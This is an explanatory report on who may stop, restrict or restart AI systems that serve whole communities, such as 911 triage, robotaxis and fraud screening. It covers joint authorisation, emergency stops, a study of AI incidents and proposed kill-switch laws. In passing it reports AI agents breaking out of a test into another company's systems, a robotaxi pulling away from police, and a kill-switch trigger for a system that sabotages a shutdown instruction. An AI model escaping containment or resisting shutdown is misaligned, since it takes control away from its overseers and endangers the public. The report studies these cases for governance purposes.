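# Human control of AI systems that serve whole communities: joint authorisation, emergency responsibilities and accountable governance

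## What these systems are and why control is given to a body

Cities, utilities and companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in services that whole populations depend on. Software sorts emergency calls, drives taxis, forecasts the output of power sources and screens card payments for fraud. A *community-serving AI system* is an AI system whose operation or stoppage affects many people who did not individually choose to use it. Someone who dials an emergency number, unlike someone who opens a chatbot on a phone, has not chosen the software that analyses the call and usually cannot opt out of it.

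Somebody has to be able to restrict or switch off such a system, and to decide when it may run again. This power can be given to a *control body*, a group named in advance with written powers to approve, restrict, stop or restart the system. It is separate from the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system day to day, including its duty staff, and from the *supplier*, the company that provides the model or software the operator depends on. Armed forces have long required several people to agree before nuclear weapons can be used, and banks do the same for vaults. There is little record so far of anyone doing this for an AI system that serves the public, so most of the experience comes from older technology.

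### Four examples

Seattle's fire department is an operator in this sense. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, describes how software from the Danish company Corti analyses every medical call to the city's 911 line. When the software classes a call as suitable for a nurse line, it prompts the dispatcher to consider a transfer there instead of sending an immediate ambulance. The dispatcher decides, and the department says there is no penalty for ignoring the message. The decision is still important because the city's ambulance contractor manages the nurse line, the usual response-time standards do not apply to it, and callers transferred there may wait hours for an ambulance. The department did not tell callers that AI was involved.

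Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, carries passengers in several American cities. The software decides when to brake, turn and pull over. Remote staff can answer a query from the car about a confusing scene, and managers decide where the fleet operates and when to suspend it. The cars also affect people who have not chosen to ride in them, such as cyclists in the next lane.

Electricity grids use AI more cautiously in some places than in others. Britain's National Energy System Operator uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output, but engineers in its control room decide how much reserve power to hold. Automation can go much further. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose leaving millisecond-level load balancing to machines, because people are too slow, and requiring human approval before anyone restores service after a failure. The paper does not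 survey what grid companies currently do.

Most people encounter the financial case daily without noticing. Mastercard's Decision Intelligence software scores the risk of a card payment just before the cardholder's bank approves or refuses it. The bank's staff decide beforehand how to use the score, and are unlikely to look at any single payment unless a customer complains.

### Control and oversight

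People often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and regulators are not much more careful. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) define control as operational action on a system, before or while it runs, to prevent a failure. Oversight is either review and repair afterwards, or work at the level of policy and governance. They take an older definition of control from research on company boards, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", whereas those who oversee watch what others do without acting directly.

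On this reading, a Seattle dispatcher who rejects a prompt exercises control over one call. Fire officials who restrict the prompts to certain kinds of call also exercise control, by limiting the system before it runs. The city council exercises oversight. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) describes council members scrutinising the programme in September 2026, with one insisting that people stay involved from end to end. Their scrutiny doesn't change how calls are handled unless someone with control acts on it. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that an alarm flagging odd behaviour prevents harm only if a person can then intervene.

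The vocabulary is not settled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" for everything from correcting one output on the spot to retraining a model or enforcing a contract. Its "real-time oversight" is called control in the narrower vocabulary. The narrower vocabulary is more useful here because it exposes a weakness in many committees, which is that they oversee a system without controlling it. A group that meets once a month to read reports is one example, whatever its charter calls its role.

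Manheim and Homewood also say that control requires either limits defined in advance or immediate human judgement while the system runs. A group is reasonably well placed to set limits, because its members can spend a week debating which emergency calls the software may handle. They cannot meet over every call, and no person or group can judge in time when a power grid needs correction within milliseconds. Much of a control body's work will therefore be setting limits beforehand, with a smaller and harder share of live decisions to stop or restart the system. Manheim and Homewood report a study by Cullen and Brennan, which found that boards of directors cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight at once. A control body that tries to review itself is likely to have the same problem.

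### One person with the switch

The simplest arrangement is to let a single duty manager turn the system off. It is fast, and everyone knows whose decision it was. It may well be the best choice for a system that affects few people.

A manager who controls the switch alone may be asleep, on leave, or without phone signal in the same storm that has put the system under strain. Nobody else can catch the manager's mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress and information overload impair judgement and narrow attention in a crisis, so mistakes are most likely when the switch matters most. Anyone who wants the system on or off for bad reasons needs to threaten, bribe or deceive only one person, or steal one password.

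Self-interest is harder to see because it seldom takes a form as obvious as bribery. A person who has championed a system has reasons to keep it running and to interpret its results favourably. A department can have the same reasons, as in Seattle, where no one alleged corruption but the fire department chose the software, ran it and reported on it. Beekman found that the department's medical director, in a news release from Corti, had credited the prompts with a 50 per cent rise in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32 per cent. The director had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent. At a symposium in 2025 he said that this had not happened, and that the next step was to use the system on more serious calls. The department had no measures to share that showed whether callers were better or worse off.

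According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned that the AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race, and the warning went unaddressed before live use began in 2023. Nobody can know whether a control body with outside members would have acted on the memo, but it would have put the memo in front of people who had no stake in the project.

The remaining problem concerns the person in control more than the public. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Manheim and Homewood similarly describe a human who is there to tick a box, in a process that was not designed to respect that person's judgement. In Seattle, both the department and Corti stress that a trained dispatcher makes every determination. That is a safeguard if dispatchers feel free to disagree. It also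 means that when a transfer goes wrong, the dispatcher is formally the one who decided, although the department bought the software and put it on live calls. A single named controller for a whole city's system would face the same problem on a larger scale, and would take the blame for a supplier's faulty update that he or she had no way of detecting.

### What a group fixes, and what it adds

The usual remedy is *joint authorisation*, a rule that an action takes effect only when several authorised people have approved it, so that no member has to carry the decision alone. The most common form is the *k-of-n rule*, which requires approval from any *k* of *n* named people. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the body can still act when two members are on holiday, but someone who wants to force an action through has to corrupt or fool three people instead of one.

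The same rule also determines how easily the body can be blocked. An action fails once *n* − *k* + 1 members refuse or cannot be reached, because fewer than *k* are then left. That takes three people under a 3-of-5 rule, but only one under 5-of-5. In a group of fixed size, each extra approval required means that a wrongful action needs one more person and a blockage needs one fewer. Improving both requires adding members, and a larger group takes longer to gather. The count also depends on members thinking for themselves, and experiments with flight crews suggest that having a second person check helps less than one would hope.

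A deadlock leaves the system as it is, so the system keeps running if the body cannot agree to stop it and stays off if the body cannot agree to restart it. A body that applies the same voting rule to both decisions has chosen which of these failures it prefers, perhaps without noticing.

Delay is the most obvious drawback of giving control to a body, but it is easy to overstate. When a driverless car is heading for a crowd, there is no time to telephone five people. Such cases call for an *emergency stop*, an immediate halt or restriction ordered before the normal approvals can be gathered. This brings back much of the danger of one-person control, so it is paired with *ratification*, which means that the emergency action lapses unless the control body later confirms it. Many decisions are far less urgent. About four years passed between the Seattle memo and the first live prompts, so a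 committee would have had time to deal with whatever went wrong there.

On the evidence, I think blurred responsibility is the more serious objection. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that automation in critical infrastructure already blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. A committee of five adds more people to that list, and each can say afterwards that the others agreed. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight often has to be spread across several people and organisations, but only where someone has explicitly allocated the tasks. The case for a control body over a single manager therefore depends on records of who approved what and on duties assigned to named members. Without these, the body may be worse than a single manager.

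### When stopping does harm

Unlike a circular saw, a service that people depend on often isn't safe to switch off. A driverless taxi that halts in a junction can block a fire engine. A bank that switches off its fraud screening has to let payments through unchecked, refuse them, or use cruder rules.

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs New Orleans's 911 service, has used an AI voice agent since autumn 2023 for repeat reports of car crashes. According to OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the agent answers only when every human operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The agent tells callers who say yes that they may hang up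 unless they were involved or have something to add.

*New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* (IBTimes UK) reports agency figures showing that the AI agent handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash. If someone switched it off at rush hour, operators who had been taking two to five of those calls would get all twenty, four to ten times as many, when all of them were already busy. The agency's director said that before it had the tool, such surges pushed more urgent emergencies further back in the queue. Stopping the agent could still be right if it were turning away people who needed help. The agency says that it audited every call in the trial and that all were "processed properly", but it did not say how it measured that. Whoever orders a stop needs some idea of how large the risks are of both stopping the agent and leaving it on.

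A *safe fallback*, a tested way of running the service while the AI system is stopped or restricted, makes the choice bearable. In New Orleans, the human queue is the fallback for an individual call. If the whole system were stopped at rush hour, the queue alone would be a poor fallback, and the city would probably need extra operators on call or a recorded message about the crash. A fallback needs testing because staff lose practice at work that software has taken over.

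A fallback can also have faults. In 2022 a Seattle retiree, Pamela Hogan, called 911 and was transferred to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never received care, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The live AI prompts began in December 2023, so they played no part in her transfer, but the relaxed ambulance standards that applied to her still apply. Switching the prompts off would not change those standards, and a control body that looked only at the software would miss the problem.

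*Restart* is the decision to return a stopped or restricted system to normal operation. There is usually more time for this decision than there was for the stop, so it is a natural one for the full group to make. The group can ask whether anyone has found the cause of the problem and, if not, whether the fallback can keep running for another day while they look.

If the law lets a control body give orders, whoever sets it up has three questions to settle: who must agree before the system starts, stops or changes, who acts when there is no time to ask them, and to whom they all answer. They need to answer to an *accountability forum*, which is a court, legislature, regulator or public body that can demand reasons, judge them and impose consequences. Seattle's council was asking for reasons in September 2026, nearly three years after the prompts went live.

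## Who may lawfully order a system to stop

A control body can give orders only if someone is legally bound to obey them. An operator may bind itself by contract or in its own rules. A supplier on another continent has usually made no such commitment, and it can ignore a committee set up by a city council unless a law requires it to comply. Legislators have begun to write such laws, mostly on the assumption that a single official will press a stop button.

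In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that a means of stopping a machine is as much an institution as a device. He asks what people can interrupt, how fast and with what side effects; who may do so, and over whose objection; what evidence is enough to justify a stop; and whose knowledge counts when people initiate, confirm or contest it.

His simplest example is an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Anyone present was allowed to press the button, and it took no expertise to see the danger. Giving people the power to stop a system therefore achieves little unless someone is also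 responsible for using it.

Seattle's fire department, which ran its own dispatch prompts, presumably had good answers to the first two questions. It was weaker on evidence and on whose knowledge counted, judging by the missing outcome measures and the unheeded 2019 memo.

The questions get harder as systems become more difficult to stop. Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that operators were trying to prevent, and stopping one train delays others. Perez treats agentic AI, software that plans and carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, as the hardest case because it may work against attempts to stop it. This has rarely happened so far outside tests. He found two cases in his incident records, one of them involving a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

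### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Those records come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

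In 972 of these incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. A stop was available in 340 of them, but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but did not. Perez judged that 506 of those lacked legal or institutional authority and the remaining 126 lacked the technology. He found no incident in which stopping was impossible in principle.

His typical case of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and no other institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. COMPAS is a community-serving AI system because the defendants had not chosen it. A control body could have taken on the responsibility for reviewing or withdrawing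 it.

Organisations were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Private organisations decided on 76, such as when a developer withdrew its product. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 and courts 41, while platforms and cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a real kill switch, accounted for only 32.

The headline finding is much less useful for transport and energy. Legal authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of the economic cases where a stop was possible but absent, and in 90 per cent of the societal ones. The share was 20 per cent (13 of 64) for physical harms and 14 per cent (5 of 35) for agentic systems, which in this coding include self-driving cars. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the Tesla's driver was killed. No committee, whatever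 its powers, could have stopped the car in time, because the technology to detect the hazard did not exist. Perez gives no separate figure for power grids, but grid failures cause physical harm at machine speed, so they probably belong in the same group as self-driving cars.

A control body could still take the rest of a fleet off the road after a crash, but the study is unclear on whether this counts as a stop. Under its rules, a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count, so a shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child scored as "no stop". Uber's suspension of its test programme after a fatal crash in 2018 scored as a stop, though it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

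The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether AI was central in 91 per cent of them, on what stopped it in 80 per cent, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still low. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he fixed after previewing 200 incidents but before applying them to the whole set, and he decided the disputed agentic and physical cases himself. He also picked 24 hard incidents on which the models had agreed, re-examined them, and changed the coding of five.

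The split between law and technology is the least reliable part. Perez has no agreement figure for it. His coding rules also class deepfakes and similar content spread on platforms as legal gaps, on the ground that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to screen such content in advance would reclassify many of the 506 as technological gaps. Deepfakes also have little to do with ambulances or payment systems.

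The 80 per cent figure covers only reported harms. The true rate of stopping is probably higher, because an engineer who shuts a system down before anyone is hurt rarely makes the news. Within the database, the finding that harmful systems usually keep running is fairly robust, since Perez reports that it holds when he counts only the incidents on which both models agreed.

### What the law provides now

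Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something, but only three of those provide a way to stop a system in operation: the European Union's AI Act, an older Korean statute on information services, and Vietnam's new AI law.

The survey leaves out older laws, such as vehicle codes, that govern activities now involving AI. This is a large omission for systems that serve communities, because California's motor-vehicle department can already suspend a driverless-vehicle company's permit and exchanges can halt trading. Stopping powers are scarce in AI law, so anyone setting up a control body should look first at the sector's older laws.

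The EU's AI Act divides duties between the supplier (the "provider") and the operator (the "deployer"). Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for triaging emergency calls and safety components in the electricity supply. Article 14(4)(e) requires the supplier to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26(2) requires the operator to assign oversight to individuals with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26(5) requires the operator to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

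"Natural persons" means individual human beings, so an operator using a control body would have to name and empower each of its members. The Act does not require them to act jointly, although it does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Under Article 26(5), an operator that saw a serious risk and kept the system running while it waited for a third approval would probably be in breach. In Europe, a control body can therefore increase the number of people able to stop a high-risk system, but it probably could not veto a stop that the law already requires.

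Articles 79 to 83 give public authorities powers that mainly concern a system's availability on the market, rather than its operation. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds that a risky system breaks the rules must order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most, and must act itself if the company does not. Article 80 lets the authority challenge a supplier's claim that its system is not high-risk. Under Article 81, if the EU finds a national measure against a non-compliant system justified, every member state must restrict the system too. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failures such as a missing CE mark.

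These powers can result in a system being switched off, because a recall can include disabling its use. But they don't let any official operate the stop function that Article 14 requires. Fifteen working days may be soon enough to correct a biased scoring tool, but it is too slow for a dispatch centre whose software has failed. The European Commission has a separate power, under Article 93(1)(c), to make the supplier of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

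Much of this is not yet binding. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Perez says Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026. Authorities therefore hold powers over high-risk systems more than a year before suppliers and operators owe most of the duties, and will probably have little to enforce until then.

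Korea comes closest to letting an official order a shutdown directly. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Those ordered to do so must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a system may not have one when an agency orders its use. Perez also doubts that a power spread across central government, with no institution to support it, would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

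Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility between companies and the state more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed to act. But both provisions apply only after a serious incident. A Korean agency may act on imminent harm, which is the better trigger for any system that can kill people, though Korean law is less clear about what the company must do without being asked. Perez found that none of the seven binding instruments fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

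### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no statute of this kind, but in June 2026 its government stopped a leading AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use. Unlike Mythos, it had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Perez recounts that three days after the release, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios story he cites.

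The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no technical means of sorting its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

The government cited national-security authorities and a demonstrated way to bypass the filters. It has not published the directive, stated its exact legal basis or disclosed a specific national-security finding. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier provides no legal basis either, because it has no provision on who may halt a deployment. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

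Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. A careful restart should depend on evidence of a repair, as this one did, but most of the statutes do not require such evidence.

The operator of a service that depends on a supplier's model would get worryingly little warning of a stop order. If a hospital had built its patient triage on Fable 5, it would have had, at best, 90 minutes to move to its safe fallback. The department that gave the order had no evident duty to find out who relied on the model. The hospital's own control body could have required a tested fallback beforehand, but would have had no say in anything else.

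Governments can also get a company to comply without issuing an order. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, under protest. The only leverage Perez identifies is a set of voluntary agreements between AI companies and a federal institute.

### Proposals for a kill switch

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Lieu, 2026), the bill's core requirement is that developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

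Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when a company must restrict or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Triggers include a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, one that ignores instructions in critical infrastructure, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate and, if possible, start by restricting access or disabling a single capability. The company would carry it out, since officials would have no access to its servers. It might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. A company that defied an emergency order could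 be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

The bill would cover few community-serving systems. It applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, and Seattle's call-analysis software almost certainly falls below those thresholds. The trigger is also narrow. Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. A dispatch tool that worked as designed and sent the wrong patients to a nurse line would not meet this definition.

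Britain's proposals were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends cyber regulation to data centres. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the first in the Commons, with support from 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would let the Secretary of State shut down an AI system, or the data centre hosting it, over a "catastrophic risk" to life, essential services or national security. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Sobel's version also has the clearest rule on restart, requiring a data centre to take mitigation measures and set up monitoring before it resumes.

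California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that directs state agencies to report on whether a mandatory shutoff for the most advanced AI models is feasible. The order does not impose a shutoff, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to maintain the ability to carry out a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

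| | US AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's UK amendment | California's executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | Not settled |
| Trigger | Listed loss-of-control events, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Catastrophic risk to life, essential services or national security | Not settled |
| Consultation | Commerce secretary and director of national intelligence | As much notice as possible to the data centre | Outside experts advise on the law itself |
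| Review | Company can apply to the secretary | Data centre can go to the High Court | Not settled |

None of the three was a working power by the autumn. Perez reported on 4 October that Congress had enacted no law for stopping AI. On 23 September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the expert group, whose recommendations were due on 16 November.

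In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea in the Lords, proposing a power to intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone weaponised it. The government resisted, and Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes its reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The government then moved partway towards the proposal, tabling its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a means of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules to follow. In the comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspection could supply the evidence for an order to stop, but the power to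 inspect is separate from the power to give that order.

The Bill was due to face a major vote on 24 November, according to Martin (2026), *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Around the same time, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set up an AI Cabinet Committee. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also calls for an international agreement, currently a negotiating aim, that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

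### Should a minister hold the power?

Supporters of government shutdown powers argue that suppliers have a conflict of interest, because a company loses money for every hour its model is off, while the harm from leaving it on may fall on people who are not its customers. Only a government, they argue, can compel the company to shut it down. Andrea Miotti of Control AI argues that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it can't shut down a system when a threat arises on its own soil, and Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process".

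The June directive suggests that a worried government will find some legal tool for stopping a system, even if none was designed for that. A statute would at least define in advance what justifies an order and give the company somewhere to appeal. This is the best argument for legislating, and Anthropic conceded most of it while objecting to the order against itself.

A minister also has to know which system to stop. During the July attack, Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A Homeland Security secretary could not have ordered the right company to stop in time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions like this. He also fears that companies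 would do no more than meet the official standard, when they might otherwise have competed on safety. The July attack supports his first point, but the second is a prediction for which he offers little evidence specific to AI.

Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays a BBC report that the British government's main objection was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would be of little use if people could still use or build it elsewhere. That is a fair answer to someone worried about a rogue superintelligence or a foreign hacker, but it has much less force for a system that serves a community. If dispatch software is sending ambulances to the wrong streets in Leeds, stopping it in Leeds solves the problem there, even if others still run the same model abroad.

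Collateral damage is a more serious worry for local services. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a blunt shutdown could do more damage than the original fault. He wants them to know what each system can reach and be able to cut off one without affecting the others. His employer sells software to such organisations, but his objection holds, particularly against Sobel's amendment, because a data centre that hosts one dangerous system may also host a hospital's records. The graduated orders in the American bill address much of this concern.

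Both proposals leave the decision to one person, and a minister's mistake affects a whole country. The American bill requires the secretary to consult two other officials, but neither has to agree. Requiring the consent of one would turn the consultation into joint authorisation, though the order would have to wait until that official could be reached.

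## Setting up the body: members, powers and limits

A city can decide who may stop the dispatch software its staff use without waiting for a national kill-switch law. It can create a control body by ordinance, or by agreement between agencies, with a charter that sets the body's members and powers. The charter must state what the body can order and what it can only recommend. Emergency managers make a similar distinction between command and coordination. Command needs explicit authority from a law or a written delegation. Coordination means supporting the people who hold command, and some groups that look powerful on an organisation chart do only this.

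### Three existing groups

American emergency services set up a *unified command* when no agency has the authority or resources to manage an incident alone. According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, representatives of the agencies agree on objectives and priorities, adopt one action plan, and order resources through one system, with no single commander. A shared staff, including one operations chief, works under them. Each agency keeps authority over its own people and equipment and remains accountable for them, according to FEMA. The group can direct whatever its members have agreed to, but the fire chief cannot order in police officers if the police representative refuses to commit them.

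Britain's *strategic coordinating group* has less power. It brings together senior commanders from the responding organisations at a site away from the scene, and the police usually chair it. Under JESIP's *Strategic Co-ordinating Group Role & Responsibilities* (2021), part of the emergency services' shared doctrine, the group sets the strategy, ranks priorities, allocates personnel and resources, and directs the recovery. But it has no collective authority to issue orders to any responder. Each organisation turns the group's directions into its own commands and passes them down its own chain, so the group can allocate ambulances only if the ambulance service consents. That consent is probably easy to get in a flood, when everyone wants much the same thing, but it would be harder to get for switching off software that a member had bought and publicly defended.

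Local resilience forums are the standing partnerships that plan for such emergencies. The College of Policing notes that a forum is not a legal entity, although the Civil Contingencies Act gives its members a collective duty to plan. A control body built the same way could not sign a contract with a supplier, so one of its members would have to sign on its behalf.

Emergency planners designed both arrangements for fires, floods and attacks, and there is little sign that anyone has used either to control an AI system. They would suit a system shared by several agencies that refuse to give up their own authority, but they would not help much against an operator who declined to stop.

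The AI governance boards in American federal agencies, by contrast, exist specifically for AI. Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires every large agency to have one. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for the executive branch. The boards began under President Biden, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the Trump administration kept them. The memorandum was still in force on 30 October 2026, when the Federal Reserve updated its *Super Intelligence (SI) Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum*.

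A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs each board, and the agency's chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board's members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It consults outside experts when it sees a need, but the memo reserves no seats for them.

The board's job is to "coordinate and govern" AI issues, but the memo gives it no power to stop a system. The duty to safely discontinue a "high-impact" system that lacks the minimum safeguards falls on the agency as a whole. The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after judging in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must coordinate with colleagues, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year, but does not need the board's consent. A named individual then signs to accept the remaining risk. So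 one official, who also has the job of promoting AI across the agency, can keep a system running without a safeguard.

Agencies can give their boards more power than this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, did so under the earlier Biden-era memo. Its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* has the board "review and make decisions on" every use that affects safety or rights, though without overriding anyone's statutory authority. GSA still called it a "decisional board" in October 2026. A city that wants its board to give orders should copy GSA's wording, because a board with only the powers in M-25-21 could do little more than recommend.

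### What the charter has to settle

The legal basis comes first, because an operator who dislikes an order will look for a flaw in it. Even OMB, when it consulted on the earlier memo, heard from a commenter who doubted that it had statutory authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules (OMB, 2024). An ordinance can bind a city's own departments, but it cannot take away powers that state law gives to someone such as a medical director. It also cannot let the board delay a stop that another law requires, such as one the EU's AI Act requires for a high-risk system.

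Defining which systems are covered is hard. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, but agencies differed widely in how many they labelled high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that safety-critical functions in emergency services and traffic control are high-impact, but only where the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase officials can use to narrow the rule.

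In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally falls outside the category. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work has supplied the justification for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the safeguards. I find his objection persuasive for emergency calls. A city that used the federal test could exclude Seattle's software because a dispatcher accepts or rejects each prompt, even though dispatchers have little time for independent review during a call.

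The safer course is to name the software in the charter and cover it whether or not a person confirms its output. Naming it also avoids arguments about vocabulary. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that the two terms currently cover the same systems, but the legal definition may change.

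The body's powers should also cover pilot programmes. M-25-21 exempts small, temporary pilots from its minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out, but someone calling an ambulance usually can't opt out.

Sharma and Pursiainen's "human-in-command" category is useful for dividing work between the body and the operator. In it, people set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, and the AI operates only within them. A control body should reserve the decisions that set or change those limits, such as going live, extending the system to new kinds of call, restarting after a stop and making major updates. To identify major updates, it could use OMB's test for a "significant modification", which is whether a change alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. The operator keeps the daily work and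 should always be free to use the system less.

Each member needs a named deputy with the same training and the same authority when standing in. Vacancies matter more than they would on an ordinary committee, because under a 3-of-5 rule two empty seats give every remaining member a veto. Removal needs equal care, because a mayor who can dismiss members at will can get any decision by replacing the people who object.

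A conflict-of-interest rule should cover financial interests and also bar anyone who chose or championed the system from voting on whether it works. The charter also has to set the quorum, the number of members who must attend, separately from the number who must approve. If three of five members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, two people can restart the system.

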